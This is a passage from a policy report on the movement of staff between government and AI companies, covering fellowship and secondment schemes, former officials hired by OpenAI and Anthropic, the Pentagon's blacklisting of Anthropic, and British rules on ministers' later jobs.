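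Congress relies more on outside money than federal agencies do. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run policy fellowships since the 1970s, mainly for people with doctorates. Scientific societies pay most of the fellows who go to Congress, while federal agencies pay the fellows they host. TechCongress, a nonprofit, uses donations to place technologists in congressional offices for about a year. A congressional office can gain an AI specialist this way without spending its own budget.

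The Pentagon's public-private talent exchange lets it borrow staff directly from companies, which agencies cannot do under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The company keeps paying its employee, who works at the department for three months to two years, with a possible extension, and then returns. Pentagon civilians can go to companies on similar terms. The department also buys a great deal from the companies involved.

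### Tech Force

The Trump administration announced the US Tech Force in December 2025, after pushing thousands of technologists out of government. It planned to hire about 1,000 people at first, mostly early in their careers, for two years on government salaries. They could then stay in government or move to industry. The administration also wanted more than 100 managers from partner companies, who would take unpaid leave and then return to their old jobs.

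By June 2026 the program had 37 partners, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. They included OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's public sector business, but not Anthropic. The partners agreed to provide training, nominate employees for government service and help create industry careers for people leaving the program. Even a young recruit who has never worked for one of these companies therefore has an organized route into them.

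Hiring went slowly at first. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reported in June that OPM had made about 200 hires, but only around 10 had started work. On November 17, Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, said that about 500 engineers were working at agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That was half the original goal and equal to about 3 percent of the more than 16,500 IT workers the government had lost since Trump took office.

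OPM expected the first manager on leave to start in early June but did not name the person's employer. Kupor's figure of 500 doesn't show how many other managers on leave followed.

These managers could keep a stake in their companies. Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares on set dates if the person still works there. Federal law forbids anyone outside the government to pay an official for government work, so OPM asked the Justice Department whether the managers could keep receiving shares. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that they generally could. The stock would count as pay for past work if the company had awarded it before the government service, under its normal policy, and delivered it on the original schedule. New awards during government service could break the law, as could discretionary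 awards made around the time the company nominated the employee.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion assumes, as OPM instructed, that employees would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company. It also relies on OPM's statement that they would work on technical projects rather than make policy. The opinion used a large, publicly traded company with many kinds of customers as its model employer and did not address stock in start-ups. Its reasoning therefore gives less assurance to employees of a privately held lab such as OpenAI, even though OpenAI is a partner.

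In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, Kupor (2026) argued that nearly everyone the government wanted from industry had such stock, and that making them forfeit it would be "unworkable". But Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in his time. Both have a point, but the difficulty depends on the job. An Uber engineer repairing a benefits website would rarely need to recuse themselves, while an OpenAI manager helping agencies choose AI models might have to do so nearly every day.

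### Britain and the European Union

British departments also take secondees from companies, universities and charities, normally for up to two years. Secondees remain employed by their home organization, which agrees with the department how to share the cost. A company can also fund experts who don't work for it. In 2025 Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research institute, for year-long fellowships in which engineers build open-source AI tools for the government. Meta releases open models, so it may gain if departments get used to such models, even if no fellow favors Meta.

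The European Commission brings in seconded national experts, usually from member states' administrations, which keep paying their salaries while the Commission adds a living allowance. The experts normally stay for up to four years and then return. This avoids most commercial conflicts of interest, but it can't bring in many people who have trained frontier models, because few of them work for national governments.

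| Scheme | Who pays the salary | Who can take part | Usual length | Return to old employer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Negotiated | Staff of public bodies, universities and some nonprofits | Up to 2 years, plus 2 | Yes |
| Pentagon talent exchange | Company | Company employees | 3 months to 2 years | Yes |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | Government | Experienced technologists | 1 year | No guarantee |
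| AAAS fellowships | Scientific society or agency | Mainly people with doctorates | 1 year | No guarantee |
| TechCongress | Nonprofit | Technologists | About 1 year | No guarantee |
| Tech Force, early-career | Government | Early-career technologists | 2 years | No |
| Tech Force, managers | Government, while company stock keeps vesting | Partner companies' employees | 1 to 2 years | Yes |
| UK secondments | Negotiated | Employees of outside organizations | Up to 2 years | Yes |
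| Meta-backed UK fellowship | Turing Institute, with Meta's money | AI engineers | 1 year | No guarantee |
| EU seconded national experts | Home administration | Mostly national officials | Up to 4 years | Yes |

### Schmidt's money in the White House science office

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act bars companies from lending employees to government agencies, but not from funding the organizations that do. This gap led to a dispute over Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief whose own advisory posts had already caused controversy. His organization Schmidt Futures called itself philanthropic but was legally a company, so it couldn't lend people to agencies. It could, however, give money to the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that was allowed to lend them.

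In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid at least two people at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One was Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden, who spent six weeks there as a fellow of the Federation of American Scientists until he became the office's acting chief of staff. According to an internal email from August 2021, which Politico obtained and Senator Grassley (2023) quoted in a letter to the office, the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. This suggests that the officials arranging his post knew where the money came from, although it passed through a nonprofit.

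Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, said its lawyers had noticed how many staff had financial ties to Schmidt Futures and feared that it was gaining influence through them, according to The Daily Beast. She later filed a whistleblower complaint.

Schmidt Futures replied in its *Statement on Science Funding* that it was one of 20 contributors to the federation's fund. It said that a neutral party ran the fund according to agencies' needs, and that Schmidt Futures had no control over who went where. It also said that its staff had made no policy decisions through the White House office, and that Politico had presented no evidence that they had.

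Critics thought that describing Schmidt Futures as one donor among many understated its role, and two reports from December 2022 support them. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* counted at least 24 fellows the federation had placed in government. It also cited an article saying that Schmidt Futures had led the creation of the project behind the fellowships. Politico reported that White House officials had sometimes treated the federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable.

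The Tech Transparency Project went further and argued that many fellows' jobs matched Schmidt's financial interests. At least six worked at the Department of Energy, for example, and he had invested in clean energy start-ups. But his investments were so broad that almost any technology post would have matched one of them. To show influence, an investigator would need a decision that helped one of his companies and evidence that a fellow had shaped it. The published reports contained neither. They did show that a private investor could help pay officials working in a field where he had invested, and that the public learned of it from leaked emails.

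### Horizon fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays fellows to work on AI and other technologies in Congress and federal agencies. Much of the institute's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

Horizon's critics worried at least as much about beliefs as about profit, which had been the main concern of Schmidt's critics. Open Philanthropy had ties to effective altruism, and some NIST staff would soon fear that Paul Christiano would bring in that movement's influence. Critics inferred that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to AI catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some people in this network favored licensing rules for powerful models, which critics thought would protect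 leading labs from smaller competitors. Horizon answered that it did not promote a policy line and that its funders had no say in choosing or placing fellows.

The story showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but it didn't show that any fellow had changed a bill to suit a funder. Members of Congress choose their fellows and can ignore their advice. Offices that already worried about catastrophic risks might also have been more willing to take a Horizon fellow, so an office's views could explain why the fellow was there. A better test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one.

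The critics' stronger argument is that donors can influence which subjects get staff. Congressional offices have little money, so a donor who pays for AI specialists can increase the attention Congress gives to AI, even if every fellow is neutral. Scientific societies have done the same for their own fields for decades. Publishing each fellow's funders would at least let others see whose priorities the extra staff reflect.

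### Is a company secondee more conflicted than a recruit?

A company secondee keeps a direct financial tie to her employer, while someone who resigned and sold her shares may have only the hope of returning. The financial tie is not always the stronger incentive to favor the company.

The Justice Department gave the example of an employee who received stock in December 2024, vesting in equal quarterly parts over three years, and who entered government for a year in January 2026. If the award was worth $300,000, she would have $200,000 unvested when she started, and $100,000 of that would vest during her government service. A decision that raised the company's share price by 1 percent would add $2,000 to the value of her unvested stock. By comparison, the hypothetical official earlier in this report, who had no stock, stood to gain $90,000 from a better chance of a job offer.

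The company's power over the secondee's job matters more than its share price. Her stock vests only while the company employs her, so if it dismissed her, she could lose the full $200,000 and the job she expects to return to. She knows this without being threatened. But because she has a job waiting, she has less reason to impress the company's rivals than a recruit with no right of return, who might try to please every lab that could hire her.

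A secondee's conflict of interest is also easier to manage than a recruit's, because her agency knows from the first day which company she will return to and can keep her away from its affairs. It can't write a similar rule for a recruit who privately hopes to work for a company later. I expect a secondee on a team testing frontier models to be useful mainly for work on tools and methods that apply to every lab, because she could not safely judge her own company's model or a close competitor's.

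### Whether fellows stay

Little is known about whether these schemes leave lasting expertise in government. The US Digital Corps, a two-year federal fellowship for early-career technologists, celebrated 71 graduates from 15 agencies in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Celebrates Largest Graduating Class of U.S. Digital Corps Fellows*. The number of graduates, who typically serve about two and a half years, doesn't show how many took permanent jobs. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for fellows to stay.

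People on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act are supposed to return to their employers, so agencies would need to judge the loans by whether projects continued and whether permanent staff learned from the visitors, not by retention. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office asked the National Science Foundation, which relies on visiting scientists, to evaluate what they contributed. By May 2021 the foundation had not fully done so.

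## Why do AI companies hire former military and intelligence officials?

AI companies that recruit from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies may want to protect their models from spies, employ people who can handle classified information, win contracts, or influence the rules on exports and government purchasing. The best-documented hires are at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Protecting models from theft

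In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general, to its board. He had led the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic spying agency, and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI said it needed to protect its supercomputers, customer data and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it.

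Nakasone's experience suits this purpose well, since few people know more about how foreign states break into networks. But the committee only makes recommendations to the full board, and outsiders can't tell whether he has improved OpenAI's security.

His appointment may also have helped OpenAI's reputation. The Decoder noted that the company had faced weeks of criticism after the departure of its "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling very capable future AI. A famous general on the safety committee might reassure customers and politicians, though keeping hackers out is a different problem from controlling AI.

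### Clearances and contracts

The evidence that AI companies hire former officials for their security clearances is mostly indirect. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A company needs cleared staff for such work, and someone who recently held a clearance can often regain it faster than a newcomer can get one. But neither OpenAI's announcement about Nakasone nor Anthropic's about its security advisers mentions clearances. Clearances probably matter more for the engineers who maintain these systems, whose hiring rarely makes the news.

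Companies' wish to win government business is easier to document, because it shows in the job descriptions of the former officials they hire. Katrina Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army, leads national security policy and partnerships at OpenAI (Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*). Joel Meyer, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, heads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies (CSET's *Advisory Board*).

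Sasha Baker's job at OpenAI combines business and policy. She had been acting under secretary of defense for policy, the defense secretary's main policy adviser. At OpenAI she first worked on partnerships between government and industry, according to *Sasha Baker '05* from Dartmouth's Dickey Center, and by April 2026 she was head of national security policy.

In August 2025 Anthropic recruited a whole group of former officials at once, for its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council. Anthropic (2025) named 11 members:

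| Member | Former post |
|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Republican senator and member of the intelligence committee |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA |
| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel |
| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Trump |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson |
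| Jill Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Biden |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate leader Chuck Schumer |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the NSA |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense under Trump |
| Jon Tester | Democratic senator who chaired the subcommittee on defense spending |

Anthropic said the council would help it find useful national security applications for its models, deepen its partnerships with government and develop industry standards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure a place in a lucrative market. The two descriptions are compatible, because finding new uses for a product inside the Pentagon is also a way to sell more of it.

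Most members only give advice, but Fontaine also sits on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board of directors.

The dates of the hires and contracts don't show that one caused the other, though they do rule out some explanations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Nakasone joins OpenAI's board |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins using Anthropic's model, Claude |
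| July 2025 | Anthropic signs a $200 million Pentagon contract |
| August 2025 | Anthropic announces its advisory council |
| September 2025 | The Pentagon demands Claude for "all lawful uses" |
| February–March 2026 | The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic and reaches a deal with OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Anthropic hires James Baker, a former Pentagon strategist |
| July 2026 | OpenAI publishes its limits on military use |

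Anthropic signed its $200 million contract a month before it announced the council, so it can't have won the contract because of the council's public standing. Individual members may have helped informally before then, and Anthropic already employed other former officials, including Tarun Chhabra, who appeared on a panel as its head of national security that same July.

### Chhabra and export policy

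Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the White House National Security Council from 2021 to 2025. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading the development of US policy on export controls, which restrict the technology American companies may sell abroad. As Anthropic's head of national security policy, he later spoke to Congress about some of the same subjects.

In prepared Senate testimony, Chhabra argued that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to keep America's lead in AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. This is good evidence that Anthropic wanted to influence policy on advanced chips. It is weaker evidence that the company changed his views, since he had worked on restricting China's access to technology before it hired him. Anthropic may have chosen someone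 who already agreed with it. Strict chip controls could also help the company by slowing its Chinese competitors, but someone with no stake in Anthropic could also favor such controls.

A less visible overlap involves the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission published a biography of Chhabra as a witness in February 2026. Six months earlier, Anthropic had introduced two members of its new council, Hodges and Kuiken, as serving commissioners. If both men still held both positions, two of Anthropic's advisers sat on the commission when it took evidence from one of the company's executives. *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) lists his job at Anthropic after his fellowship at the Hoover Institution, but a reader would have had to check Anthropic's website to learn that the two commissioners had joined its council. This does not show that the commission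 changed its advice.

### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

Former officials do not always protect a company from the government. By late 2025, Anthropic's advisers included a former acting secretary of defense and a senator who had overseen the Pentagon's budget, but the company still fell out badly with the department.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes the account of the dispute's start that Anthropic gave in a later court petition. The Pentagon had been using Claude under a special policy for government users. In September 2025 it demanded to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon would not accept those bans.

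On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that OpenAI had reached its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected.

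Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found that the law behind it, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", did not cover a supplier enforcing the limits in its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government said it planned to appeal.

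On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives didn't matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the two laws use different definitions. The decision does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

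Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The administration urged the full court on November 18 to refuse, and the request was still pending two days later. Morse predicted in Lawfare that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three similar rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### What the hires could not buy

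Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, far more than its $200 million contract was worth. Its former officials evidently could not prevent this. A lack of Republican contacts does not seem to fully explain why. Chhabra had served under Biden, and the study of Senate lobbyists found that contacts lose much of their value once they leave office. But the council also included Shanahan and Gordon-Hagerty, who had served in Trump's first administration, and Hodges, who had advised the Republican Speaker of the House. OpenAI also reached its deal even though Baker and Mulligan had both come from Biden's Pentagon.

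The companies' outcomes differed more because of the terms each would accept than because of the people each employed. Both had well-connected former officials, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's central demand. Contacts and inside knowledge are little help when the president and the defense secretary have publicly taken a side and the company's chief executive won't give way.

This is only one case, and nobody knows how Anthropic would have done without these people. They may have helped it win business earlier or persuaded other agencies to keep using Claude. Contacts may also be most useful in small decisions that never reach the defense secretary or the newspapers.

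Another dispute suggests that former officials are less essential. During 2026 the government placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models. Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, led the negotiations that got them lifted, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*. Brown is a technical executive, not a former official. He became the company's main representative in Washington and met Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in September, but the Pentagon said its position had not changed. Brown may have succeeded with the Commerce Department because he could discuss the models' security in detail, or because that department was more willing to compromise.

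Anthropic kept hiring former officials after the blacklisting. In May it recruited James Baker, who had run the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, an internal think tank, from 2015 until the Trump administration closed it in 2025. Washington Technology's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would study AI's effects on American institutions and on competition with China. The company probably wanted his knowledge more than his contacts, since the administration it was fighting had closed his office.

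### Surveillance and limits on military use

Some critics fear that former spies will bring the interests of their old agencies into companies that hold a lot of personal data. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents about mass surveillance in 2013, responded to Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board by writing "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024, in Fortune). He believed there could be only one reason to appoint a former NSA director.

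OpenAI had given a different reason when it announced the appointment, saying Nakasone would help protect the company from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". The NSA both breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, so his career is consistent with either explanation. Supporting Snowden's suspicion would require evidence of something OpenAI did afterwards, such as giving an agency data that the law didn't require it to hand over. The appointment alone shows only that someone with close ties to the NSA gained influence over the company's security decisions.

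Critics also worry that companies will relax their limits on military use once they employ people from the military. OpenAI's Pentagon deal heightened this concern. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at the company, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization deserved "more deliberation than they got". Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse such uses.

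OpenAI replied with national security principles in July 2026. It said its contracts did not allow the military to use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It also argued that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April, Sasha Baker had endorsed "appropriate human judgment" in military uses of AI. Her phrase allows more discretion than a ban, because people can disagree about how much judgment is appropriate.

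On paper, OpenAI's limits look much like the two that Anthropic refused to drop. The wording that binds the Pentagon may differ, or the companies may have different powers to enforce it, but the companies' own summaries are not enough to establish this. It is also unclear what part OpenAI's former officials played in the deal.

Anthropic employed many former officials yet kept its two main restrictions on the Pentagon despite serious consequences, which is some evidence against the critics. But Anthropic says it gave up all its other restrictions, and it had already built Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that refuses fewer requests involving sensitive material. A company that wanted Pentagon business might have made these concessions without hiring anyone from the Pentagon.

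Pentagon officials, by contrast, complain that Anthropic's limits let a private company restrict what the military may do. In November Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has replied that the military should make operational decisions and that his exceptions concern only broad areas of use.

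### A Palantir officer for the government's cybersecurity agency

People with security expertise also move from industry to government. On November 9, 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks and helps defend critical infrastructure such as power grids. LoSapio is chief information security officer at Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software to defense, intelligence and homeland security agencies. He appears never to have worked in government, according to TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*.

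CISA needs technical leadership. It has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025, and nearly 1,000 of its employees have left or lost their posts since Trump returned to office. In CyberScoop's *CISA director pick already drawing concern from Hill Dems over Palantir connection*, a cybersecurity executive who had worked with LoSapio, the pick for director, calls him an "exceptional choice" because he defends a company that many hackers target.

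Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the committee that considers LoSapio's nomination, questioned whether he was independent enough. Her main objection was to Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE and CISA are both part of the Department of Homeland Security, so LoSapio would join a department that buys from his current employer. Recusal could keep him out of decisions about Palantir's contracts but would not address Hassan's doubts about his judgment.

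Senators have since questioned him about proposed cuts to CISA's budget and staff. The Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* described him as one of several nominees facing obstacles, and the Senate had not confirmed him. His chances may worsen in January, when Democrats take control.

On the day of LoSapio's nomination, former politician Jon Tester announced that Palantir had hired him, according to Evans (2026), in *Trump Picks Palantir's Security Chief To Run CISA*. Tester, whom Anthropic had named to its council a year earlier, said he would advise Palantir and not lobby for it.

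## What do AI companies gain when they hire policy officials and legislative staff?

Former policy officials and legislative staff can help an AI company in three main ways: they know people who still work in government, they understand how bills and regulations get written, and they may improve the company's own policies. Someone who left office years ago, or whose party has lost power, has fewer contacts to offer. To judge what a company wanted from a hire, we need to know what the person did in government, how recently, and what the new job involves.

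### Elizabeth Kelly and Chris Liddell at Anthropic

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. She stepped down soon after Trump took office in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments", according to Fortune (2026). The institute wrote no binding rules. The Biden executive order that led to the institute required companies training the largest models to share some safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

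Kelly's contacts in the executive branch were probably of little use to Anthropic when it hired her, and her title doesn't suggest that she lobbies. But she knew how government testers work and which results alarm officials, and that knowledge is useful to a company that submits its models for testing.

Hiring people like Kelly may even have lost Anthropic goodwill. Varnham O'Regan reported in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that several hires of former Biden staff in early 2025 had annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. That June, Anthropic nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, then called it off and promoted Sarah Heck. A company that mainly wanted contacts would probably have hired the Republican, though the candidate may have been unsuitable for other reasons.

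Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a prominent Republican, to its board on February 13, 2026. He had been deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, which ended five years earlier, and had helped oversee technology, economic and regulatory policy. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his judgment and experience of governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Liddell had also been an executive at Microsoft and General Motors, so he was qualified for the board apart from knowing people around Trump.

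Two weeks after Liddell's appointment, Trump and Hegseth announced that they would blacklist Anthropic. This isn't a fair test of whether his contacts help the company, because its dispute with the Pentagon had already lasted five months.

### Dean Ball and Thomas Lind at OpenAI

Dean Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026, about a year after the White House published the AI Action Plan he had helped write. The plan set out what federal agencies should do about AI. It did not bind companies, but it could affect them through permits, purchasing and later rules. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump’s AI-policy architect* (2026) argued that such a move blurs the line between writing the rules and benefiting from them. OpenAI had pressing reasons to want political advice because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and 42 state attorneys general had just opened an investigation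 into it.

Ball leads a small team called Strategic Futures. Its subjects include catastrophic risks, AI that improves itself, job losses, and relations between labs and governments, according to Outlook Business. He told Axios he would work on OpenAI's frontier policy and internal governance. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* reports that he called the frontier lab a new kind of institution that he had a chance to shape. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said they wouldn't always agree and that he wanted Ball to "pressure-test" the company's thinking.

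This description fits the third explanation, better policy inside the company, more closely than it fits lobbying. But a company would also describe the job this way if it mostly wanted to know how White House officials think. Ball is an unusually good test case because he often published his opinions before he joined, including criticism of AI companies. If OpenAI adopts a costly safeguard that he had called for as an outsider, that would be some evidence that he influenced the company. If he drops his old criticisms without giving reasons, the job may have changed his views.

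Thomas Lind had a much shorter gap between jobs. He was head of policy for Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and was still preparing to leave in mid-June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He then joined OpenAI. Cairncross had been arguing with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead the administration's response to AI. Someone who had just left that office would know what each side wanted and whom to call, though that knowledge dates quickly. Contacts are therefore a more plausible motive in Lind's case than in Kelly's. Sihao Huang also left the federal government to join Anthropic.

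### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and state policy

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, co-led the state's working group on frontier AI with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. In June 2025 the group recommended that AI developers disclose more about their safety practices, and in September California passed a transparency law that covers Anthropic. Cuéllar advised on policy but did not vote on the law or enforce it.

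In January 2026 he joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and in August he left it to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He now leads its policy work and its relations with governments worldwide. He said there was "no more consequential place" to work on how democracies set the terms for AI. He could use his contacts, his knowledge of procedure and his views on policy in this job, so it isn't clear from the title alone which of them Anthropic valued most.

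The move also raises a question about oversight within Anthropic, because a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to choose directors whom its executives will like. Trustees have no financial stake in the company, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it announced Cuéllar's appointment to the Trust, but that rule doesn't remove this conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar chose directors for this reason. In January he was planning to return to Stanford University to run two programs.

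OpenAI has hired for state politics too. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported three recruits:

- Jessica Schumer, who covers the Northeast, was chief of staff of Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and later ran Amazon's public policy work in New York.
- Caulder Harvill-Childs, who covers the Southeast, worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives and then for Meta.
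- Thomas MacLellan, who handles state cyber defense policy, worked for the National Governors Association and several security companies.

OpenAI wants large states to adopt similar AI laws, which would amount to a national standard without Congress. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism". A company with that plan needs people who know how state legislatures work and can get meetings with legislators.

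Schumer's father leads the Democrats in the US Senate. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer’s daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* linked her hiring to the possibility that a Democratic House would investigate technology companies. Her family connection may well help OpenAI, but it didn't come from her government job, and a cooling-off period would not affect it. Her Obama-era post ended about a decade ago, and her more recent experience in New York is closer to what OpenAI has asked her to do.

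### Rishi Sunak, Liam Booth-Smith and George Osborne

As Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and set up what became UK AISI. His government published a pro-innovation white paper on AI and introduced a digital markets law that affects AI companies. He left office in July 2024, and about 14 months later he sought approval to become a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Liam Booth-Smith, his chief of staff, had already taken a full-time job in the company's external affairs team after a gap of just over 11 months.

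The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which closed in October 2025, set five conditions for Sunak (*Advice Letter*, 2025) and six for Booth-Smith (*Advice Letter*, 2025). The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and the other conditions lasted two years from the day each man left government.

| Subject | Sunak | Booth-Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged information | May not use it | May not use it |
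| Lobbying the UK government for Anthropic | Banned | Banned |
| Advice on UK government bids and contracts | Banned | Banned |
| Other contact with the UK government | May not start it | May not have any for Anthropic, unless the government starts it |
| Advice to the company | Only strategy, economics and geopolitics that don't conflict with his time in office | Nothing on policies he had handled, or for clients he had dealt with in office |
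| Contacts from office in other governments and organizations | No separate condition | May not lobby them to win business |

According to the Cabinet Office, neither man had made a decision specific to Anthropic. Both had attended a meeting in May 2023 with its chief executive and the heads of other AI companies, though Booth-Smith said he had only observed. He had also applied for an advertised job, which makes it less likely that the job was a reward for past favors. The committee saw little risk of such a reward in either case. It worried more about what the two men might do next, since Anthropic was expanding in Britain and wanted government business.

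Sunak, who is giving his pay to a charity that he and his wife founded, told the committee that his background in finance and technology made him a natural fit, more than his time in office. That is hard to accept in full, because far fewer people have run a government than have worked in finance. But Anthropic hired both Sunak and Booth-Smith even though the conditions forbade most of what a company hiring them for their contacts would want, and it had other staff deal with the British government. In City AM's view, companies want people like Booth-Smith largely because they know how civil servants make AI policy and what worries them.

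Anthropic might also have been willing to wait for the two-year limits to end. They ran out in July 2026, about nine months after the committee published its letter on Sunak. Separate parliamentary rules still ban both men from paid lobbying because Sunak is an MP and Booth-Smith is a member of the House of Lords.

George Osborne faced no such limits when he joined OpenAI in January 2026. He was Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, according to Reuters' *OpenAI taps former UK finance minister Osborne to lead global Stargate expansion* (2025), so any two-year limit would have expired in 2018. He runs OpenAI for Countries, which helps governments build AI infrastructure and adopt the company's tools. OpenAI's chief operating officer said governments needed help seeing how AI fits into their economies and public services, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne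 for Global AI Push* (2025). By early 2026, Osborne and Lehane were pitching the project to officials, RTÉ reported.

Osborne therefore deals with governments much more directly than the terms for Sunak and Booth-Smith allowed. He can't offer recent inside information, and he left office well before frontier AI became a major concern of ministers. OpenAI probably gains from his name, which helps to get meetings in many capitals whether or not his old colleagues are still in office, and from his understanding of what a finance minister needs to hear before spending money.

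### How many registered lobbyists had government jobs?

American lobbying records give a better idea of ordinary hires than these prominent cases do. When a company first registers a lobbyist, it must state any senior or legislative post the person held in the previous 20 years. One example is the registration form that Fierce Government Relations, an outside firm, filed to lobby for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists seven Anthropic employees as lobbyists. All seven had held government posts, according to job histories on Legilist, a site that compiles lobbying records. They had worked for members of Congress, a congressional committee, federal departments or the White House, and they include people who had served both parties.

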